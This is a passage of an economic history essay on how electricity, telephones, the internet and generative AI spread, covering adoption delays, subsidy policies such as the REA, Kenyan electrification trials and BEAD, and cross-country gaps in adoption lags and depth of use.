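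The economic historian Paul David used the history of the factory motor to explain the delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, restated the argument with more data. Computers and other office machines provided about 5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1985 and about 14% in 1990. Electric motors' share of factory horsepower had grown from 5% in 1899 to 12% in 1904. If the two measures are comparable, Solow was writing at a stage like 1900, when motors had not yet affected national productivity either.

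David also argued that firms had adopted computers without reorganising around them. In the 1980s, for example, general-purpose personal computers displaced machines built for a single task, such as word processors. Staff could do many new things, but they also spent unplanned time on formats, file storage and software updates.

Other economists thought there was less to explain and no need to assume a hidden payoff that would appear later. Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1997 that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. Hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software about 0.7%, and their stocks were growing at 17% and 15% a year. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives a contribution to economic growth of only about 0.26 percentage points a year.

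Output per hour in American private business then grew faster, by about 2.5% a year in 1995–98 compared with 1.5% in 1990–95. When David wrote in 2000, even optimistic economists thought it was too early to rule out a temporary boom. The faster growth lasted until about 2005. The surge was about as long as the one in factory productivity in the 1920s, but smaller.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a more exact account of the delay. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also invest in such things as training and new ways of organising work. Official statistics include the labour this takes as an input but leave most of what it produces out of output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and rises above it later, in a J-shaped curve.

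A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it moves 10 of them from production to redesigning the work around new software. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods let every worker make 15% more.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
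| 0 | 100 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $11.5m | $115,000 | $115,000 |

The last column values the redesign at the $1 million of goods the firm gave up each year to do it. Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1 and jumps by 28% in year 3, but the firm never became less productive, and its real gain was 15%. The same arithmetic applies to any technology, including AI, that firms must reorganise their work to use.

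### A delay is no proof of a later payoff

Now suppose the redesign fails and the workers return to their old methods in year 3. The statistics for years 1 and 2 are the same as if it had succeeded, but measured productivity then only returns to $100,000, and the firm has given up $2 million of goods for nothing. We would expect a slump after heavy investment whether or not a payoff follows.

Arguments from electricity have a serious selection problem. Historians study the factory motor because it succeeded, and they give much less attention to technologies that disappointed for thirty years and kept disappointing. David made a similar point about computers, writing that the gains were "neither assured" nor safe from the cost of ideas that lead nowhere. If we explain every disappointing year as part of the delay, no evidence can count against the theory that the gains will eventually come.

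Comparing firms is a better test than waiting for national figures. If a technology will pay off once firms redesign their work, firms that have already done so should be ahead. Crocker's reports from 1901 were early evidence of this kind for electricity. The evidence Damron assembled a century later from North Carolina mills is much better. Feigenbaum and Gross cite similar work on predictive analytics, software that forecasts outcomes from a firm's data. The benefit to firms depended on what else they had, including other information technology and educated workers.

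## Which policies sped up these rollouts, and which delayed them?

Connections to a network usually rise after a government subsidises them, but they were often rising already, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the subsidy sped them up. A fair test compares the places a policy reached with similar places it missed, much as Damron compared cotton mills that electrified with mills that did not. A few of the policies below have had a test that good. For others, the only evidence is the timing and a rough comparison between countries.

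### Loans for farm power lines

In 1935 about nine in ten American farms had no electricity, because utilities doubted that rural lines would be profitable. In the 1920s the industry's trade association supervised an experiment that connected 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000 (Lewis and Severnini 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*).

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935. It lent money to build lines from the existing grid to farms, and generated almost no power itself. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how the lending worked. Farmers usually formed a cooperative owned by its customers, each risking only a $5 membership fee. The group mapped the line it wanted, secured rights of way and negotiated with a supplier to buy power in bulk. REA engineers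 then checked the plan, and the REA rejected it if the bulk price was too high for the cooperative to repay its loan. A difference of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour could be enough for rejection. Successful applicants got a 25-year loan at about 3%, and the REA also made five-year loans for wiring homes.

Private utilities could borrow on the same terms, but many did not apply because they expected to lose money at the rates the REA allowed. Cooperatives received 90% of the funds. Some utilities sent representatives to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted, and the fears this raised stalled several projects. Many states had no clear way to incorporate an electricity cooperative, so the REA drafted a model law, which 23 states had passed by 1940.

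The typical loan was $230,000, for 250 miles of line and about 800 customers. At 3% interest over 25 years, the cooperative repaid $1,091 a month, or $1.36 per customer. At 5%, roughly the rate on a farm mortgage, it would have repaid $1,345, or $1.68 per customer. Discounted at 5%, the savings were worth about $43,400 on the day of the loan, a subsidy of 19% of the amount borrowed. If private lenders would have charged 6%, the subsidy was 26%.

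Cheaper lines saved customers far more than cheaper credit did. The typical loan works out to $920 per mile, while utilities had estimated $2,000. At $2,000 a mile and 5% interest, each customer would have owed $3.65 a month. Lower building costs cut that by $1.97, and a lower interest rate saved another 32 cents. Crews using assembly-line methods also cut construction time by more than 60%.

The government got nearly all of its money back. At the end of 1942, 0.7% of borrowers were behind on their principal payments, and more than half were ahead of schedule.

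### Would farms have got power anyway?

REA-financed lines reached 956,000 farms by 1940. The country had about 6 million farms, so these connections account for the whole rise in the share of farms with electricity, from 10.9% in 1935 to 25% in 1940.

But private utilities might have connected many of the same farms. According to Kitchens and Fishback, 3.2% of farms had electricity in 1925 and 10% in 1930. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope, b, of about 0.24 per year. If farms had resumed that curve from their 1935 level, 29% would have had power in 1940 and 90% by about 1953. The actual figures were 25% in 1940 and more than 90% by 1950. By this measure, the REA did little more than return farms to their pre-Depression path.

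That path probably overstates how fast the utilities would have connected farms. In the 1920s they were connecting the farms that were cheapest to reach, and a curve drawn through two early points also predicted too early a finish for American homes in general. The share of farms with electricity barely changed between 1930 and 1935. Many farmers gave up their telephones during the 1930s, which gives some idea of what the Depression could do without a programme of this kind, since Congress did not extend REA loans to telephones until 1949. The comparison is imperfect, because farmers could save money by cancelling a telephone, while those without electricity had no bill to cancel. Still, the loans probably brought power to most farms some years sooner than they would otherwise have got it, and to remote farms many years sooner.

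In Minnesota, the share of farms with electricity rose from 30% in 1940 to 79.7% in 1945, according to MinnPost (2017). This later growth is harder to credit to the loans, because farm incomes rose steeply during the war and many farmers could by then have paid for a line on less generous terms.

### What the power was worth

Kitchens and Fishback tested whether the loans made farming more productive, using 1,377 mostly rural counties. In simplified form, their equation is:

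ln Y(1940) − ln Y(1930) = α + β × (REA loans per farm) + controls

Y is an outcome such as the value of a county's farm output, and β is the extra growth that came with each extra dollar of loans per farm. The controls include the county's distance from power plants and transmission lines, its condition before the programme and the other federal aid it received. For total farm output, β was 0.0004. Counties with REA projects received an average of $77 per farm, which implies extra growth of 77 × 0.0004 = 0.031, or about 3%. Farm output in these counties fell by about 12% over the decade, and would have fallen by about 15% without the loans. Land values also held up better, and infant mortality fell further. The loans had little effect on retail earnings or manufacturing.

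The REA may have lent to counties that would have done better anyway. To check this, Kitchens and Fishback ran the same calculation on the 1920s, before the REA existed, and found that counties that later received loans had not been growing any differently. This makes long-standing differences a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out that some counties were better placed to recover in the 1930s. Distance from the grid explains only 3.3% of the variation in loans per farm, so most of what decided where the money went is unmeasured. For example, counties whose farmers were good at organising a cooperative may also have been good at other things that helped them grow.

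Lewis and Severnini compared counties as large power plants opened nearby. More than 600 of these plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms near one were more likely to get electricity. Farms used only a small fraction of the output, so companies had chosen the sites to suit city demand and supplies of fuel and water. The comparison therefore avoids the problem of how counties were chosen and comes closer to an experiment. Lewis and Severnini found that access to electricity raised farmland values and farm employment, and the estimate of 24% of a year's income that Sablik cited comes from their study. The benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even with fewer than four farms per mile.

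Power companies had not built rural lines partly because they earned only what farmers paid for electricity, which did not reflect all of its benefits. The REA estimated, for example, that running water saved a family of five over 300 hours and 350 miles of walking a year. Utilities also underestimated demand. Farmers in the Red Wing trial used 50% more electricity than expected.

Early access to electricity had lasting effects on where people lived. By 2000, counties that got it early had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late. Some of these people would otherwise have lived in another county, so the figure is a poor measure of what the whole country gained.

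### When Kenya tried something similar

Kenya set up a Rural Electrification Authority in 2007, and within seven years it had brought power to 89% of the country's identified markets, secondary schools and clinics. But Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, surveyed 150 communities in western Kenya and found that 94.5% of households within 600 metres of a transformer had no connection. The standard connection charge was $398, in places where most people earned less than $1,000 a year, and 95.5% of unconnected households named the price as the main obstacle.

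With the Authority's help, Lee and colleagues then offered connections at different prices, which they assigned to whole communities at random. Differences in take-up therefore can't be due to richer or keener villages getting better offers.

| Price of a connection | Households offered it | Rise in take-up compared with full price |
|---|---|---|
| $398 (full price) | 1,150 | – |
| $284 | 380 | 6 percentage points |
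| $171 | 379 | 23 percentage points |
| Free | 380 | 95 percentage points |

Only about 1% of households bought at full price. The government had expected much higher take-up at $171, the price it later chose for a national programme.

Connections are also cheaper to build in bulk, and the experiment measured by how much. If M is the number of households connected in one community, the average cost in dollars of each connection was about:

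2,453 / M + 999 − 3.2M

Homes share the cost of poles and wires, so the cost per home falls quickly as more join. Lee and colleagues estimated that connecting one household alone would cost about $3,450, connecting ten would cost about $1,210 each, and connecting every household would cost an average of $739 each. From the prices households were willing to pay, they estimated that a connection was worth about $147 to the average household, a fifth of the lowest cost. They found no meaningful gains in income, health or children's test scores about 16 and 32 months after connection.

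Some of this low demand came from the terms of the offer. Households had eight weeks to pay, and many poor families could not have raised $171 in that time. An REA cooperative had asked for $5 and recovered the rest through monthly bills over 25 years. Kenyan households also waited seven months on average for the work to finish, and power cuts made the service less valuable. But households that paid nothing for the connection also used very little electricity, which a shortage of cash to connect can't explain. They may have lacked the money for appliances, which federal credit programmes helped American families to buy in the 1930s.

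The pattern may last longer than 32 months. Masselus (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households were still unconnected, and those with power used little of it, with no increase over time.

The American and Kenyan results are consistent if the REA succeeded because farmers already had uses for power and enough income to pay for it. In that case, American farmers lacked only someone willing to build the line, whereas rural Kenya already had lines.

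### School internet and the E-rate

A subsidy can also go to an institution that will certainly use it. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 created the E-rate, which pays 20% to 90% of the cost of internet connections for American schools and libraries and gives the largest discounts to schools with many poor pupils. Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?* reports that in California in 1996–97, the most affluent schools had the internet in about half of their classrooms and the poorest in 8%.

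Because the discount varied, schools faced different prices for the same services. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, used these differences to estimate how much of the growth in California's school connections came from the subsidy. After a few years, schools had about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than they would have had without the subsidy. In an earlier version, they estimated that a 10% cut in price raised schools' internet investment by 9% to 22%.

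Test scores did not measurably improve. The study covers only the first years of the programme, when teachers had little experience with the internet, so it was reasonable to guess that gains would come later, as they did with electric motors in factories. Two decades later, the gain still hasn't appeared. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, and colleagues examined nearly every school in Florida from 2016 to 2019 and found that the link between E-rate money and school performance was "minuscule at best". By then almost every school was online, so the Florida figures measure the value of better connections and can't show what a school would have lost without a connection.

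### BEAD, five years on

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) is the closest modern equivalent to the REA but has moved much more slowly. Congress gave it $42.45 billion in November 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The first customer came online four and a half years later, in May 2026, when a Nebraska company upgraded three radios that can serve 93 homes and businesses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nebraska's Vistabeam Turns on BEAD Connection* (2026). The REA had financed about 250,000 miles of power line by the same age.

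Most of the delay was administrative. The Commerce Department set each state's allocation in June 2023, and the states then ran competitions among internet providers. In June 2025 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, dropped the programme's preference for fibre and made every state cancel its provisional awards and start again. Michigan had already worked through 392 applications, as Clark (2026) reports in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*. An April 2026 audit by the department's inspector general found delays in an earlier round of federal reviews and incomplete records of why NTIA had made its decisions.

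NTIA approved the last of the 56 state and territory broadband plans in August 2026. Together they cover 3.79 million homes and businesses and would spend $18.19 billion on building, or about $4,800 per location before the providers' own contributions (Neenan, 2026, *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend*). More than $21 billion in BEAD funding has no agreed use, because NTIA has repeatedly put off telling states what they may do with it.

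Construction has begun in some states. Arkansas made its first payment only in October, for fibre to more than 13,700 homes and businesses (Krishnan, *Arkansas Makes First BEAD Disbursement as Broadband Projects Move Into Implementation*, 2026). Researchers estimated in September that the plans had left out about a million eligible locations, and NTIA seemed to be aiming for about half of them (Neenan, *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*, 2026). In early November the Commerce Department sent states lists of locations for a further round of grants, a process that will take nine months (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026). Providers have four years to build once they sign a contract, so some of these customers could wait until 2031.

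Some places got service without BEAD. Illinois cut its planned satellite connections by more than half after new federal maps showed that many of the locations already had coverage or did not belong on the list. Other federal money was also available. *Agencies Should Take Steps to Better Target Underserved Areas and Consider Sustainability* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed nine broadband programmes that four agencies had run since 2020. BEAD's eventual effect will therefore be smaller than its count of connections. Some providers may also have held off building in the hope of a grant.

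### The Bell patents and the independents

Telephone policy in the United States was mostly about who could compete. Alexander Graham Bell's two main patents gave his company a legal monopoly until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Between 1885 and 1894, the number of American telephones grew by about 7% a year, to about 285,000. Thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives then entered the business, and over the next 13 years the total grew by more than 25% a year, to about 6.1 million in 1907. Independents owned nearly half of these.

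Bell's own network grew roughly tenfold in the same period. The company had concentrated on businesses in large cities, but when rivals appeared, it cut prices and expanded into smaller towns. Independent companies were strongest in the Midwest, which helps explain why most farms in Iowa and Nebraska had a telephone by 1920.

Some of this would have happened with the patents in force. Equipment was improving, the economy recovered from a severe depression after 1897, and Midwestern farmers were better off than Southern ones. But growth quadrupled within a few years of the patents' end, and it was fastest among customers whom Bell had neglected. Telephones also spread quickly in Stockholm, where Bell had no patent. A local company undercut the Bell exchange there, and by the mid-1880s the city had more telephones for its size than London, Paris or Berlin. The patents may have helped Bell raise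 the money for its first exchanges, so there might not have been more telephones in 1880 without them, but by 1890 they were very probably slowing the spread.

Competition inconvenienced users because rival companies in the same town often did not connect to each other, so a shopkeeper might need two telephones. In the Kingsbury Commitment, a 1913 settlement with the US government, AT&T (Bell's parent company) agreed to stop buying competing companies without approval and to let independents connect to its long-distance lines. This let the independents' customers call much further. But the settlement also encouraged companies to divide the country into local monopolies, and in 1921 Congress made it easier for them to merge.

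The 1913 Kingsbury Commitment has no clear effect in the growth figures in either direction. Telephone growth fell to about 6% a year between 1907 and 1920, but the retreat from competition doesn't clearly explain this, because most of the slowdown came before 1913 and any technology slows as it approaches its ceiling.

### State monopolies and mobile licences

In most other countries the government ran the telephone service, often through the post office, and customers commonly waited years for a line. In 1960s France, people complained of long waits both for a telephone and for a dial tone. In the mid-1970s the French government made the telephone a priority and let the service borrow heavily, and the number of lines roughly tripled in under ten years. The service was a state monopoly throughout, which is evidence that the earlier delay came from a lack of money to invest rather than from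 state ownership.

Poorer governments rarely made that choice. When mobile telephones arrived in the 1990s, many of these governments licensed competing private companies, and mobile use soon overtook fixed lines that had taken decades to build. Kenya had two competing mobile companies from 2000, while its neighbour Ethiopia kept a state monopoly until 2022. In 2010 Kenya had about 60 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, and Ethiopia had fewer than 10.

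Kenyans were also two to three times richer on average, which would have produced a gap under any policy. We also can't easily separate the effect of competition from that of the technology, because masts were much cheaper per customer than wires and usually arrived along with the new licences. Still, a sixfold difference is very large for neighbouring countries with access to the same equipment.

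### Standards and the terms of access

Britain's electricity supply shows how a lack of common standards can slow a network. An 1882 act discouraged early investors by letting local authorities buy out a private supplier after 21 years, which Parliament extended to 42 years in 1888. Hundreds of small municipal and private suppliers grew up, each with its own equipment. Around the end of the First World War, London had some 70 power stations and ten different frequencies. A motor or appliance that worked in one district might not work in the next, and stations could not easily share power.

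The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created a Central Electricity Board to link Britain's most efficient power stations in a national grid with a single frequency. The share of homes with electricity rose from about a third at the start of the 1930s to about two-thirds by 1939. The grid must have caused some of that growth by lowering the cost of generation, but how much is uncertain. Builders also put up more than two million houses in that decade, most of them wired from the start. Britain had been slow to electrify partly because its gas lighting was cheap and good, and the United States had reached 68% of homes by 1929 without a national grid.

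Rules about attaching equipment had a slower effect. AT&T used to forbid customers to connect any device it had not supplied. The Carterfone was a cradle that joined a telephone handset to a two-way radio, and in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that customers could use it and similar devices if they did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective box from it to connect other companies' equipment to its lines. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced the boxes with equipment registration and standard sockets.

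The Carterfone ruling let other companies compete with AT&T to sell modems, and by the 1990s modems were cheap and anyone could plug one in. The ruling probably helped home internet access spread, but it did not make it possible, since AT&T had rented out modems since around 1960. A closed network could also spread quickly if its owner paid for the equipment. France's telephone monopoly began giving customers free terminals for its Minitel online service in the early 1980s and had several million in use by the end of the decade, when few American homes were online.

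The price of a call had a more visible effect. Most American households paid a fixed monthly sum for local calls, so dialling an internet provider cost nothing extra per hour, while Europeans generally paid by the minute. In December 1996 AOL, the largest American provider, replaced its own hourly charge with a flat $19.95 a month. Members stayed online so much longer that for weeks many got a busy signal. The wires, modems and most of the members were the same as the month before, so we can be fairly sure the price caused the change.

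Per-minute charges had less effect on how many people went online than on how much they used the internet. Freeserve, a British provider launched in 1998, charged no subscription and made its money from a share of the call charges. It signed up more than a million people within a year, even though they still paid for every minute.

### Which policies have the best evidence behind them?

Cutting the price of getting connected has the strongest evidence of speeding up rollouts. Lower prices substantially increased the number of connections in a randomised trial in Kenya and in a comparison of schools that paid different prices under the E-rate. Neither study found a measurable benefit to households or pupils in the years that followed. If a government paid for everyone's AI subscription, it could expect many more subscribers, but these results give no reason to expect that this alone would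 improve schools or raise incomes.

There is also good evidence that public credit combined with engineering and legal help sped up rollouts, though it applies only to people who wanted the service and could pay for it monthly. Borrowers repaid the REA's loans with interest, and two studies using different methods found that farmers gained from electricity. The evidence that the loans helped is much stronger than the evidence for how many years they saved.

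In several countries and periods, telephone service grew faster after new companies were allowed to compete with a monopoly, often among customers the monopoly had ignored. This doesn't prove that competition caused the growth, because nobody randomised the expiry of the Bell patents or the award of mobile licences, and incomes and equipment were changing at the same time. France is the main exception. It expanded its telephone network quickly under a state monopoly, but this required a government willing to borrow for a decade.

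Common standards and open sockets probably mattered too, but their effects took so long to appear that they are hard to separate from other causes. Among the policies that caused delay, BEAD's restart is the best documented because the delay can be measured from dates. States that had already chosen their builders in 2025 had to choose them again.

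## Did the gaps between rich and poor places close?

Poorer countries once waited decades longer than rich ones for a new technology and now wait only a few years longer, but for most of the past two centuries they fell further behind in how much they used each one. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) documented both trends and asked how much of the growth in the income gap these trends explain. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. "Western" here means 17 countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison grouped together, including Japan and Australia.

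### Late starts and shallow use

If we plot each country's telephone lines over time, relative to the size of its economy and on a logarithmic scale, the curves have much the same shape, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Some countries' curves are further to the right because the telephone arrived later, and some are lower because the country never used telephones as much. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn worked out how to convert the horizontal distance between curves into an adoption lag in years. Comin and Mestieri added a way to convert the vertical distance into a measure of depth of use.

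In simplified form, the curve for one technology in one country is:

ln Y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − D)

Y is use of the technology relative to the economy, t is the number of years since its invention, and D is the adoption lag. b and c are the same for every country, so only a and D can differ. Comin and Mestieri estimated b and c mostly from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller a moves it down.

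The bend in a country's curve helps show whether use is low because the technology arrived late or because people there use it little. Between the first and second year after a technology arrives, ln(t − D) rises by 0.69, but between the fiftieth and fifty-first it rises by only 0.02. A country whose curve still bends sharply must therefore have started recently, while one with a low but nearly straight curve started long ago and uses the technology little. Researchers can estimate the lag this way even where nobody recorded the first telephone line, but only if the records begin early enough to show the bend. Many did not, and Comin and Mestieri kept only 65% of their 1,841 estimates.

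One study covered 25 technologies, from the spinning machinery of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 42 years overall, 130 years for spinning machinery and six for the internet. Depth of use in non-Western countries was 47% of the Western level.

The 47% is an index that already allows for poorer countries buying less of everything, so it does not mean that they had 47% as many telephones per person. It also seems to understate the gap, because 306 of the 1,189 estimates in the average are for the Western countries themselves, whose average is 100% by definition. Leaving those out gives about 36%.

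The trends matter more than the averages. The figures below come from the lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted through their estimates:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Depth of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival time between Western and other countries shrank from 42 years to about three, while depth of use outside the West fell from over half the Western level to a quarter. The trend in depth fits the data much less closely than the trend in arrival time. Outside the West, a technology's year of invention explains 41% of the variation in arrival lags and 11% of the variation in depth.

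### How much of the income gap this accounts for

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, the best available technology starts improving ten times faster in 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine. Each country's benefit depends on how soon it gets each new technology and how much it uses it, and countries differ in no other way after 1765.

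In this simulation, the income gap between the West and the rest of the world grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000. The actual factor was about 3.9, so the model accounts for about 75% of the increase. Western incomes grew 0.60 percentage points a year faster than incomes elsewhere in the model, and 0.75 points faster in Maddison's data.

In reruns of the model with one trend switched off, late starts account for half of the widening in the income gap during the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags narrowed the gap, but shallower use widened it by more. If depth of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the relative incomes of the two groups in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

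Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why use diverged, and their model does not show that shallow use made countries poor. Poverty could itself cause shallow use. They allowed for this by assuming that a country with 10% more income uses 10% more of a technology. When they instead estimated the relationship from the history of rich countries, 10% more income went with roughly 16 to 20% more use. With those estimates, the decline in depth was only slightly slower, at 0.44% instead of 0.50% for each later year of invention.

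A harder problem is that bad schools, weak courts or an unreliable power supply could cause both low income and shallow use of technology, and the model's estimate of technology's effect on income would then include theirs. The grouping of countries also exaggerates the divergence a little. Japan was not rich in 1820 but counts as Western, so one of the most successful cases of catching up raises the Western average instead of the non-Western one.

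### The 2026 update

Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise for WIPO with 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. The mean lag was 41 years, and depth of use in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones. (This average, too, seems to include the advanced economies. A calculation in the same paper that separates the two groups gives 44%.) Results for some of the technologies were:

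| Technology | Invented | Mean adoption lag | Depth of use, relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 years | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

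According to the paper's summary, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to match with the table, where the only two technologies from after 2000 have lags of seven and two years. It fits technologies from the 1950s to 1970s better, since mobile phones, personal computers and kidney transplants all have a mean lag of 14 years, but the fall is large either way.

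Some of this narrowing comes from how the lags are counted, however. A lag can be estimated only where a technology has already arrived. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country in them can have a lag of more than 14 years, and a country that gets 4G in 2030 is not yet in the average. Also, 4G is an improved version of a network that most countries already had, so companies could put new equipment on existing masts. Newer technologies without that advantage still spread slowly, with mean lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

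### Have poorer countries caught up in depth of use?

The results for 3G and 4G are the main evidence that the gap in use has begun to close. Menéndez, Fink and Raffo (2026), in *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, call them "compelling evidence of technological leapfrogging", or skipping a stage that richer countries went through.

But the data behind these results count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Coverage also can't exceed 100% of the population, so once rich countries are fully covered, any new coverage in a poor country narrows the gap. How much people use a technology has no such limit. In the ITU's figures, internet use and data traffic per subscription are both still several times higher in rich countries than in poor ones. The table's data for mobile phones and the internet count phones and users, and both are still below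 half the advanced level.

The convergence is also less certain than the headline suggests. Only 98 of the 251 country estimates for 2G, 3G and 4G were good enough to use. Depth in developing economies rises by 1.2% or 0.45%, depending on the calculation, for each year later that a technology was invented after 1990. Lags for these technologies have been shrinking faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, but that comparison has only 12 estimates from advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution about it.

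Incomes have started to converge, with poorer economies growing faster on average than richer ones since the mid-1990s. Fink and colleagues note that this coincides with the convergence they find in technology, but they do not claim that one caused the other. The timing gives little reason to credit 3G and 4G, because the faster growth began before either existed.

Technical knowledge shows the same difference between arrival and use. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* measured how long it takes for a new patent to cite an earlier one. In 1988, citations from abroad took 12% longer than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had practically disappeared. Yet the United States takes three years on average to build on a breakthrough invention from India, while India takes 11 years to build on its own. Patents are easy to read anywhere, but few countries have enough engineers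 and companies to use them quickly.

### Did generative AI reach every country within days?

WIPO's report puts generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, at the end of the historical trend, and gives the example that ChatGPT reached virtually every country within days. That may well be close to the truth, since people could open the site in any browser where it was available. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) found ChatGPT traffic in 209 of 218 economies, but its count is from March 2024, 16 months after the release, so it can't show which countries had users in the first week. At launch, more than 70% of the traffic came from the United States, though this fell to 25% within a month.

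Even if the claim is exactly right, it describes only the adoption lag. Fink and colleagues left generative AI out of their estimates of depth because there are too few years of data. They suggest it may follow 3G and 4G towards convergence, since it also runs on infrastructure that already exists. But 3G and 4G converged in coverage. The equivalent for a website is being able to open it, which nearly everyone with an internet connection could do from the start. Access is a poor guide to how much people will use it. In May 2025, ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

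### Gaps inside countries

The gap in electricity between American towns and farms, and the longer-lasting gap in telephones between richer and poorer states, were gaps in how many people were connected. Such gaps close if nearly everyone eventually gets a connection. Many people expected the internet to also help remote places catch up economically, because a firm in a small town could reach distant customers and suppliers as cheaply as a firm in a big city. The journalist Frances Cairncross called this "the death of distance".

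Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, tested the idea on US counties between 1995 and 2000, when most American businesses first went online. They distinguished basic use, such as email and web browsing, from advanced applications that could cut the cost of dealing with suppliers and customers and needed skilled staff to install and run. Their earlier work had found that firms in thinly populated areas were especially likely to adopt basic internet use. For the newer study they compared each county's wage growth with its firms' investment in advanced applications:

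ln(wages in 2000) − ln(wages in 1995) = β × advanced internet use + controls

Across all counties, wages grew slightly faster where advanced internet use was higher. The relationship was much stronger in 163 counties that in 1990 had more than 150,000 people and were in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in IT-intensive industries. In the other counties, advanced internet use and wage growth seemed unrelated. Advanced internet use explained over half of the difference in wage growth between the two groups. The journal version, *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012), says, "The internet is widespread, but the economic payoffs are not."

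We would also expect the technology boom of the late 1990s to raise wages most in the 163 counties, even without new software in local firms. Forman and colleagues tried to rule this out. They found that the association began only in 1996, after businesses had started to go online, and that it held when they used predictors of internet investment in place of the investment itself. But the stock market boom was gathering pace in the same years, which weakens the evidence from timing. They also had only average wages for each county, so they couldn't tell whether existing workers got raises or better-paid people moved in. Five years is also a short period, and firms in small towns might have benefited later, as many factories did from electric motors.

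The wage gains appeared only in places that were large and high-income and had both an educated workforce and computer-using industries. This fits the finding that firms benefit from a new technology when they already have the other things it needs. It also suggests that American programmes to subsidise internet infrastructure would have had limited effect, since they mostly paid for connections and rarely for training.

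Individuals differ in a similar way once they are online. Sociologists call this the "second-level digital divide", as distinct from the divide between people with and without a connection. In an early study, published in 2002, Eszter Hargittai asked 54 randomly chosen internet users in New Jersey to find various things on the web. They varied greatly in whether they succeeded and how long they took. Older people did worse, and people with more experience did better. The sample was too small to give national figures, but a household survey would have counted everyone in it as an internet user.

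### Skipping a stage

Late starters sometimes have an advantage because they can go straight to a better technology. Kenya had only about one landline per 100 people when mobile phones arrived, and tens of millions of Kenyans got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline.

Many Kenyans then skipped bank branches as well. In 2007 Safaricom, the country's largest mobile company, launched M-Pesa, a money service. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits it to an account on the customer's phone. The customer can send the money by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. M-Pesa spread quickly because people already had phones, and it worked on almost any handset.

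The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. They compared places where many agents had opened with places where few had, so some of the effect may come from whatever attracted the agents. An effect is still plausible, because a family that can receive money from relatives within minutes is less likely to sell its animals after a bad harvest.

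Places can skip an older technology only when the newer one does not depend on it. Mobile networks replaced the telephone wire to the home, but they still need electricity and long-distance cables. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of international data traffic, and sub-Saharan Africa is especially exposed when they break. Electricity is harder to skip. A small solar panel can light a house and charge a phone without a grid connection, but it can't run a refrigerator or a grain mill. Menéndez and colleagues point out that the large productivity gains come when households use electricity for more than lighting.

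A country that skips one stage can also fall behind at the next, as most low-income countries have with 5G. M-Pesa works over text messages, but some services need a smartphone and a fast connection.

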